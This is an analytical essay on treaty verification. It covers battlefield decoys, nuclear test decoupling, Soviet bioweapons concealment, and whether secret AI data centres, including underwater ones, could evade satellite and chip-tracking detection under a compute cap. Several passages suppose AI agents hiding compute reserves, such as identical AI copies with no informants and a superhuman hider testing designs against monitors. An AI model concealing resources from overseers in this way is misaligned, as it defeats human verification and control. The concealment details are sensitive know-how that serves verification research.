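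Russia has bought a growing number of inflatable models from China to attract Ukrainian drones (Brüggmann, *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, 2026). The models include aircraft, tanks and air defence systems (Militarnyi, *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes*, 2026). Russian troops have also begun setting up fake air defence posts along roads in occupied territory (Militarnyi, *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions*, 2026). Some dummies are meant to be noticed, such as the conspicuous fake weapons that Ukrainian drone operators found close to real ones that were much better hidden (Defense Express, *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*).

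Public reports mention forged signals less often, but both sides have uses for them. Ryan and Singer report that in December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. The attack then came from somewhere else. *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026) describes Mockingbird, a transmitter that an Estonian company presented in November 2026. It imitates the radio signals of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, but a product launch doesn't show that the device fools anyone.

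These reports show that decoys are cheap and common, but they provide much less evidence of how often decoys work, because most of the ground decoys in the news are ones that somebody recognised. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, says that their effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not an observed result. He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise familiar fake signatures, so a decoy may work best the first few times.

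### The case for a transparent battlefield

The opposing view is that cheap sensors will leave nowhere to hide. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, quotes Christian Brose of the arms company Anduril predicting this, though Corn himself expects generative AI to increase uncertainty in war as well as reduce it. Ryan and Singer report that almost anyone can now buy high-quality commercial satellite images of most of the Earth's surface, and that cameras, microphones and other civilian sensors provide further data.

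The fighting in Ukraine supports much of this. Hvizda, Frederick and colleagues find in *Dispersed, Disguised, and Degradable* that persistent surveillance, linked to long-range weapons, has made attacks harder when neither side controls the air. They expect this surveillance to force armies to disperse. Maurin agrees that concealment alone no longer protects moving troops, and he recommends decoys for that reason.

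Some ways of fooling AI also work less well in the field than in the laboratory. An earlier RAND report found that adversarial attacks, which are patterns designed to stop an AI system from recognising an object, are hard to design and use in practice. It also found that simpler tricks often work better, and that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the danger further. Seekers also train against decoys. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese drone regiment added fake targets to its drills in 2023 so that its pilots would learn to tell them from real ones.

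But seeing every object doesn't reveal what its owner intends to do with it. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a war game in which no forces were hidden. One side attempted nine feints. A computer system identified four of them, and the human staff identified three. Nine feints are too few to rank the computer above the staff, and the system is now very old, but both missed most of the feints.

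Decoys in Ukraine have made it harder to identify objects, even though sensors have made their presence hard to hide. A limit on total stocks depends less on intentions than a battle does, but the seeker still has to know which of the objects it sees are real.

### When the seeker can wait or visit

Much of a decoy's value in war comes from the enemy having to judge it quickly and from a distance. An air defence crew has minutes to decide whether to fire at a drone and cannot look inside it first. Deception in war also often needs to last only a short time. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) recounts how American bombers used deception in June 2025 to keep Iran from knowing where and when they would strike, which mattered only until the bombs fell.

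A party checking a cap usually has more time. In the Central African Republic, contractors from Wagner, a Russian private military company, set up a training camp in a ruined palace around 2018. CSIS's *Hiding and Finding* compares satellite images from before they arrived with images from each year afterwards. The later images show repairs, new buildings and firing ranges spreading into the rainforest. The case shows how much slow, repeated observation can reveal about a known site, but it is little evidence about finding an unknown one, because the analysts already knew where to look.

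Long observation also makes decoys more expensive. An inflatable tank needs to look right for a few hours, but a fake data centre would have to draw power, give off heat and receive deliveries for months. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 10-megawatt decoy site would use about $7 million of electricity a year. A visit would probably cost far less than that, and would show whether the site was real unless the hider had also put convincing machines inside. The hider could more cheaply make the real site look like an ordinary business, so that every such business serves as a free decoy.

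Inspection visits change the result of the calculation above even without a better sensor. An army might fire 60 missiles at 60 flagged sites and waste 50 of them, but inspectors could check all 60 in a few months. Exposure of a decoy would also hurt the hider more under a cap than in war, where it loses only the decoy, because its rival would want to know why it had built a fake.

The seeker can use deception too. In January 2025, Maurin sent a fake radio call for help, supposedly from a trench near the city of Pokrovsk, expecting Russian troops to intercept it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. From this, the Ukrainians learned who held the trench. A seeker under a cap might likewise announce an inspection of one site and watch for movement at the others.

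All this depends on access. Geist and Blumenthal doubt that even sincere efforts at openness would reassure rivals who suspect each other of staging what they show. Visits are also better at exposing decoys than at finding real stocks that no sensor flagged, which probably include the hider's best-concealed equipment. The seeker has months only if the reserve is slow to use. If it could do its damage within days, the seeker would be nearly as rushed as an air defence crew, and decoys would regain much of their value.

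## Underground nuclear tests and secret germ weapons

Access to a site matters less when evidence of a weapons programme crosses borders. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a state that wants to test in secret first has to muffle the explosion. A factory that grows anthrax bacteria gives off almost nothing that a distant sensor could pick up, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty against germ weapons for years.

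### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in solid rock pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. The shock travels as body waves through the Earth's interior and as surface waves along the top. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger surface waves for body waves of the same strength. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US scientific study, describes some mine collapses in 1995 that looked like explosions at first because their surface waves were weak. But the rock around a collapse moves inward, so the ground moves in the opposite direction from an explosion.

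Seismologists use the strength of the body waves to estimate the yield, which is the energy of the explosion expressed as an amount of TNT. For an explosion packed tightly into geologically stable rock,

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tons). One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, and cutting the yield to a tenth lowers the magnitude by 1. In regions with active faults the constant is about 4.05, because seismic waves travel less efficiently there.

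Mining adds to the seismic background, and American mines set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons every day. But miners usually fire a sequence of small charges, which can last tens of seconds, because that breaks rock better. In the former Soviet Union, this typically made the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same total size, so most mine blasts never register at distant stations.

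A hider could fire a nuclear device during a mine blast, but the device's sudden release of energy would stand out unless it was less than about 10% of the total. For the largest routine blasts, that limits the hidden explosion to between 20 and 60 tons. Seismologists can also compare an odd signal with the many normal ones from a busy mine. Hiding a test in an earthquake is even less practical, since the hider might have to bury the device and wait years for a large enough earthquake nearby.

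### Muffling a blast in a cavity

The most serious method of concealment is decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then raises the gas pressure in the cavity. If the cavity is big enough, its walls flex and spring back without breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker. The decoupling factor is how many times weaker they are.

Early estimates of this factor were very high. In March 1959, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reported a panel's theoretical figure of 700. At that factor, a state could have hidden a 3,500-kiloton test from a network able to detect 5 kilotons, though the panel doubted that anyone could dig a large enough hole. The panel also admitted that it knew nothing about how cracks in the rock would behave, and asked for experiments.

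The physicist Albert Latter had helped develop the idea at the RAND Corporation. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) described the first experiments, which used up to 2,000 pounds of conventional explosive in salt cavities. When the salt stayed within its elastic limit, the signal was about 120 times weaker than from the same charge packed into salt. One charge exceeded that limit about 15 times over, and its signal was still about 30 times weaker. Latter concluded that a state could hide a 20-kiloton explosion in a cavity meant for one or two kilotons.

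American scientists then tried it with nuclear explosives. On 22 October 1964 they set off Salmon, a packed 5.3-kiloton explosion, at a depth of 830 metres in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. It left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 they set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. *Sterling revisited*, a later analysis from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gives the same yields and cavity size. It also found that the frequencies in Sterling's signal matched the theory. The original analysis had missed this match because it mishandled noise.

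The measured factor was about 72, so the 380-ton explosion looked like one of about 5 tons. Calculations just before the test had predicted 125. According to the National Research Council, a re-examination published in 1990 found that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70.

In March 1976 the Soviet Union tried a larger explosion, firing 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a cavity about 74 metres across that a 64-kiloton explosion had created in 1971. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15. Computer models adjusted to fit Sterling had given 50 to 65. The device was roughly two to three times too powerful for its cavity. Latter's 20-kiloton test would have been at least ten times too powerful, so its signal would probably have been reduced even less. Even with a factor of 15, it would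 have looked like a 1.3-kiloton explosion.

### What muffling costs the hider

The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield. Fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt about a kilometre down requires a cavity with a radius of about 25 metres, or a volume of 65,000 cubic metres. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water, or some 460,000 cubic metres. The hider must then get rid of the brine without anyone noticing. In hard rock, the hider must dispose of rubble instead, and radioactive gases such as xenon may escape through cracks.

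Muffling a test therefore weakens a signal that lasts seconds but requires months of construction, which must also be hidden. Radar satellites may detect the ground sinking above the cavity, and everyone who works on the project has to keep quiet. Designers may also need several tests, because they may not learn enough from a single small explosion to build a new weapon.

Better-placed seismometers can also recover some of the muffled signal. In calculations for a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion, the cavity weakens the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, 30 at 15 vibrations a second and 10 at 25. High frequencies fade quickly with distance, but nearby stations can record them. A seeker allowed to install stations around a suspected region therefore gets both a stronger signal and the frequencies that the cavity suppresses least.

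### The network and its threshold

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that monitors ground vibrations and sound in the sea and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. It has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) put the network's detection threshold at about 0.5 kilotons of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which is good evidence that it works for ordinary tests. But North Korea announced those tests, so they are little evidence of how well the network would detect explosions that a state had muffled.

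A muffled explosion looks like a packed one whose yield is smaller by the decoupling factor, so the threshold, the smallest yield the network can detect, rises by the same factor. The table compares the network's worldwide threshold with the thresholds in two cases where, according to the National Research Council, stations could detect much smaller explosions. The Council thinks a cautious cheat could count on a factor of at most 20 in hard rock.

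| Search | No muffling | Factor of 20 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a test anywhere in the world | 500 tons | 10,000 tons | 35,000 tons |
| Detecting a signal from the Russian Arctic test site | 15 tons | 300 tons | about 1,000 tons |
| Detecting a signal from about 300 km away in north-east China | 2 tons | 40 tons | 140 tons |

The 35,000 tons in the first row is only a theoretical figure, because experts generally consider the method impractical above 10,000 tons. The Council's seismologists judged that the countries of most concern to the United States could not credibly hide even tests of 1,000 to 10,000 tons by muffling the signal 50- to 100-fold. The other two rows are less reassuring than they look, because a station can detect a weak signal whose cause no one can identify.

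Old recordings can help identify a secret test years later. In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the Soviet Union had set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine on 16 September 1979. Two seismologists then used signals from a Norwegian array to find that a magnitude 3.3 event had occurred at noon Moscow time that day, as the newspaper had said. The signals had been on record for 13 years, but they became much more informative once the report supplied a date and a place.

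### The accusation of 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of using decoupling to hide them. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes him as saying that China conducted one such test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

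A second American official later gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Their estimated positions, in north-western China, are roughly 60 kilometres from each other. It added that both were far below its threshold, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from its data alone.

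By the formula above, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a packed explosion of about 20 tons in stable rock, or 50 tons where faults are active. China's test site at Lop Nor has no thick salt, so a tester there would have to use hard rock. If the decoupling factor was 10 to 20, the true yield would have been 200 to 1,000 tons. That range fits the accusation, but the calculation assumes the explosion was muffled, so it isn't evidence of muffling. A small earthquake could also produce this magnitude.

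China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which relied on the CTBTO's first statement. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim. The United States may have evidence it has not published. The test-ban treaty provides further ways to settle such a dispute, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications.

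Hiders and detectors both keep learning. On 30 September 2026, the United States detonated conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026).

### A weapons programme that looked like ordinary biology

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own germ weapons programme. Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft of the treaty. The Soviet leaders could therefore sign and hide their weapons without expecting inspectors.

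In 1973 the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that carried out much of its germ weapons work. Smithson estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Many Biopreparat plants also had a real civilian purpose, making medicines and veterinary products for sale. Fermenters that produce drugs, dairy products or alcoholic drinks can also grow bacteria for weapons, and it is hard to tell which they are for from a satellite image or a walk through the building.

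The programme was also easier to hide because a vial of bacteria can start a large batch, so a plant doesn't need a steady supply of rare material that others could track. The programme relied on spare capacity as well as finished stocks. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, that could start making agents within a year of an order. A seeker that counted only stored weapons would have missed most of that threat.

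The organisers also limited what each person knew. New recruits often believed they were doing ordinary research. Officials told scientists at the second level of clearance that their work was purely defensive, and told only those at the third that it was for attack. Few people knew everything that went on in their own institute. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that officials kept the programme even more secret than nuclear weapons because, unlike the nuclear arsenal, it was illegal.

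Such a weak signature also makes it hard for an honest party to prove its honesty. The United States ended its own programme in 1969 and began converting its laboratories. The Soviet health minister toured a former American site in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued, although Soviet intelligence never found it. That failure proved little, because a search would probably have missed a real programme too.

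### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count of 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true numbers are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

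A newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés published an initial report that October. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people.

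American intelligence agencies rejected that story, but the biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He changed his mind only after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, when his team saw tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. The team also found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

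The hider made a fatal mistake in public and the seeker noticed, yet the two sides argued about the cause for more than a decade. A nuclear explosion above the network's detection threshold would have been much harder to explain innocently. Even proof of an airborne leak would not have established a treaty violation, because the treaty allows defensive research and a small leak could have come from a defensive laboratory.

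### The smallest harmful amount

A seeker can reliably verify a ban only if it can detect the smallest harmful amount. Otherwise, the hider can keep a dangerous stock that the seeker will probably miss.

If one kiloton is the smallest nuclear test worth preventing, the seeker has a margin without muffling, because the worldwide detection threshold is half a kiloton. Muffling that weakens the signal by a factor of 20 raises that threshold to 10 kilotons, which is ten times too high, but a good regional network that can detect 15 tons unmuffled would still detect anything above 300 tons. If tests of a few hundred tons also matter, as the American accusation implies, even that network has no margin. Part of the disagreement over a test ban is therefore about how useful a small test is to the state that conducts it.

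For anthrax, the comparison is far worse for the seeker. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* notes that the Sverdlovsk leak may have contained only several milligrams of spores. Meselson put the upper limit at a gram, but American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. A later Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, and the United States didn't learn the full extent of the operation until its experts visited in 1995. Even if the leak was a kilogram, the plant could have produced about 300,000 times as much in one run.

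A leak that kills dozens of people would not change the balance between two great powers, so the harmful amount for a resource cap is larger than these figures suggest. It is probably still far smaller than the output of a plant like Stepnogorsk. The parties can lower the detection threshold by adding sensors or inspections, and can use vaccines, antibiotics and protected buildings to raise the amount of a germ weapon that a cheat would need. A cap on computing could work in the same way if the parties made themselves safe against any reserve too small to find.

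### A secret that a person gave away

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet germ weapons institute, defected to Britain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Satellites, intercepted messages and a deadly accident had raised suspicion, but none had shown how big the programme was. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail.

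Detecting the violation did not immediately stop it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders up to fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed although he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Russia still kept three military laboratories closed to foreign visitors in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

Inspectors can sometimes expose a secret weapons programme without a defector's help. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's germ weapons programme among its civilian laboratories and forced the government to admit it. Smithson takes this as proof that biological inspections can work. But Iraq had just lost a war, and two equally strong agents might not give each other that much access.

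Human sources also take a long time to emerge. If the Soviet programme had employed 65,000 people throughout the 18 years before Pasechnik left, it would have produced one senior defector in more than a million person-years of work. Many employees disliked the work, but they feared the consequences of leaving and had no free press or independent parliament to turn to.

A party made up of copies of one AI system might contain no potential informants. The copies could all share the same goals, so that none objected to a hidden reserve, and their owner could erase what each had learned once its task was done. But their similarity also puts the hider at risk. A group of people usually contains a few who can be bribed or persuaded and many who cannot, while an argument or hacking method that works on one copy may work on all of them. This helps a seeker only if it can reach a copy, which could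 be easier if the agents had agreed to let each other inspect their code.

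## Secret data centres on land and under the sea

Today's proposed AI agreements would limit computing power. A secret data centre, like a germ-weapons plant, looks like many innocent buildings. But it draws a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat for as long as it runs, so a large enough site should be hard to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. They allow about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 need about 10 megawatts. The largest known sites roughly fit this rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers public data on AI, estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for its computers. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 megawatts.

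### How the signals shrink with the site

The three smaller sizes in the table follow Koopmanschap and Barten. The top row adds the features that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses to recognise large AI data centres in satellite images.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | Innocent sites with similar signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Extensive cooling plant, rows of backup generators, a substation | The largest factories and cryptocurrency mines |
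| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from above. Cooling towers and large chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so cooling towers beside it would look unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and can be cooled by the kind of air conditioner that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

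A hider could disguise the 10,000 H100-equivalents by putting them in a factory ten times larger than they need, where cooling towers are common. It could also add a secret room to a declared data centre, where high power use is already expected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking for such rooms.

Some data centres have inconspicuous cooling without any attempt to hide it. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into less space.

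A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see in electricity records, but many other customers draw power just as steadily. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts.

A hider can avoid buying electricity from a utility by generating its own, but this leaves other traces. A 10-megawatt site running on diesel would burn roughly 60,000 litres a day, which would take about two road tankers to deliver. A gas pipeline would attract less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten add that private power plants may become normal if governments encourage data centres to generate their own power.

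Other sensors are useful mainly for checking sites that someone already suspects. Drones show more detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Ground instruments can detect vibration from fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but only from nearby, and padding under the machines may absorb too much of the vibration for them to detect. Internet traffic reveals little because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site.

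A smaller site also employs fewer people who might talk, and it leaves fewer permits, sales records and news reports.

### What one satellite test found

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

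The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that caught half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. They don't report the classifier's false alarm rate, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

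A superhuman seeker could probably find data centres smaller than 10 megawatts by combining images with other records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests temperature as one clue. A working data centre's temperature may change little over the day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. But better analysis cannot recover a feature that the image doesn't contain, and a data centre in a container with an ordinary air conditioner may have no distinctive features.

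The test also provides little evidence about deliberate concealment, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat separately and call under-investigated. A superhuman hider could run the seeker's likely methods on its own designs and keep changing the designs until they passed as ordinary buildings. Better analysis probably still helps the seeker more at 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the hider would have to hide about 100 megawatts of heat. With only 1,000, the hider probably gains more from cheap changes to an ordinary-looking building than the seeker gains from better analysis.

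### Counting the chips instead

A seeker can also count the chips that manufacturers have sold and work out where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million chips to a named owner and attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

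Epoch AI has since located much more. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the older one counts all chips sold, not only those in use. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Still, the difference is large, and an earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Many of the sites missing from these counts were probably never secret.

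The other 54% isn't necessarily secret either. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, most of them in the United States, and says it may miss many below 100 megawatts. Its database lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for their computers, an average of nearly 160 megawatts each. The count is therefore weak evidence about how easily anyone could find a 10-megawatt site.

It is also weak evidence about secret sites of any size, because Epoch AI usually starts with information that somebody has published. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched satellite images of Madison County, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A hider could keep its plans out of the news and avoid reusing a design.

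Once researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size fairly well. Epoch AI calculates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where those were available. Such measurements help check whether a declared site stays within its limit.

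### Where the missing chips might be

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership supports the idea that many untraced chips have ordinary owners. Its "Other" category has no full breakdown, and in the charts it includes some known smaller owners such as Tesla.

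The bound has a weakness, though, because a chip counts as traced if its owner is known, even if its location is not. A state that wanted a secret reserve could take chips from a well-known company on its own territory, and those chips would still count as traced.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China. The chips had legal buyers first, so sales records may list some under the wrong owner.

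Superhuman skill would probably help the seeker find chips that already exist when an agreement starts, because the seeker could compare millions of invoices, deliveries and repair orders that nobody has time to check today. The hider could forge its own records, but they would also have to match those held by suppliers and shipping companies. The hider's best chance would be to divert chips before anyone began tracking them.

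### The largest site that could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they say concealing 100,000 would be difficult. The range is a judgment based on weak evidence, since no one has publicly tested how well a seeker finds sites designed to fool it.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* considers the secret diversion of AI chips. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. A passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could secretly obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation. The reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing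 Plan A* (2026), is that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead to most of the rest.

Those percentages of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to between 20,000 and 280,000. This range overlaps with Koopmanschap and Barten's, but it is a total that the hider could split among several sites. The project's members disagreed about the estimate while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain about it.

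A hidden site of this size could exceed most of the limits in current proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations. The limit is 10<sup>24</sup> in one, 10<sup>25</sup> in another and 10<sup>27</sup> in the other two. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if every H100-equivalent performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, about half of an H100's top speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

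| Limit on a training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 3 years | 4 months |

A seeker would have about three years to find the smaller site before it completed a forbidden run under the highest limit, but little more than a day under the lowest. One proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, far smaller than anything satellites can pick out.

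Better chips would shift the advantage towards the hider, because satellites and electricity meters can detect how much power a site uses but not how much computation it does with that power. If superhuman engineers made chips ten times as efficient, a 10-megawatt site would hold 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Physics limits chip efficiency, but today's chips are far from that limit. More efficient training methods would have a similar effect, because a hidden site could do more with the same chips.

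### Putting a data centre on the seabed

Seawater hides a data centre from cameras and cools it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents about 35 metres down. If the chips were H100s, they would draw about 70 megawatts. Servers and network switches would raise the total to about 150 megawatts, and denser hardware could raise it to 200.

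Existing underwater sites are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 on 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander is the only one now running commercial underwater data centres. Its newest site, near Shanghai, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and isn't fully submerged.

Teague and colleagues assume sealed pods of 2 megawatts each, which is more than any independently verified underwater pod has used. A site would need 75 to 100 of them, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares. Supplying power would be feasible, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts. Keeping the machines working would be much harder, since nobody can reach into a sealed pod to replace a cable.

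### How much the sea would warm

The heat from the pods would warm the water flowing over them. A satellite can notice this only if the change at the surface stands out from natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C in the calmer ocean basins. Teague and colleagues calculate the slowest current that would keep the warming to 0.3°C. If the heat mixes evenly into the passing water,

current = heat output ÷ (heat capacity × warming × width × depth)

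For the hider's worst case they take a 200-megawatt site only 100 metres wide, with the heat mixing into a layer 10 metres deep. A cubic metre of seawater needs about 4 million joules to warm by one degree, so

current = 200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres a second

At that speed, about 167 cubic metres of water cross the site every second, and each carries away 1.2 million joules. Most open coastal water moves faster than this. The table shows how the result changes with the site and the water. The first row and the last two use Teague and colleagues' assumptions, and the second and third rows each change one assumption.

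| Case | Heat | Width | Mixing depth | Current | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact site in a current | 200 MW | 100 m | 10 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.3°C |
| Same site, deeper mixing | 200 MW | 100 m | 35 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.08°C |
| Wider site | 200 MW | 300 m | 10 m | 0.17 m/s | 0.1°C |
| Sheltered water or a lake | 150 MW | 300 m | 35 m | 0.005 m/s | 0.7°C |
| The same in summer | 150 MW | 300 m | 10 m | 0.005 m/s | 2.4°C |

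A quiet inlet or a lake would therefore be one of the worst places for a secret site. The calculation is only a rough guide to the open coast, because it assumes a steady current and even mixing. Tidal currents slow almost to a stop when the tide turns. If the water stood still for half an hour, 200 megawatts would warm the top 10 metres above a 1.7-hectare site by about half a degree. But to detect this, a satellite would have to pass overhead at that moment, under a clear sky.

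The satellites are also poorly suited to the task. Landsat-8 measures surface temperature at a resolution of 100 metres, so the smallest site would fill only one or two pixels. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear plant in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant releases its heat from one point at the surface. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres but lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

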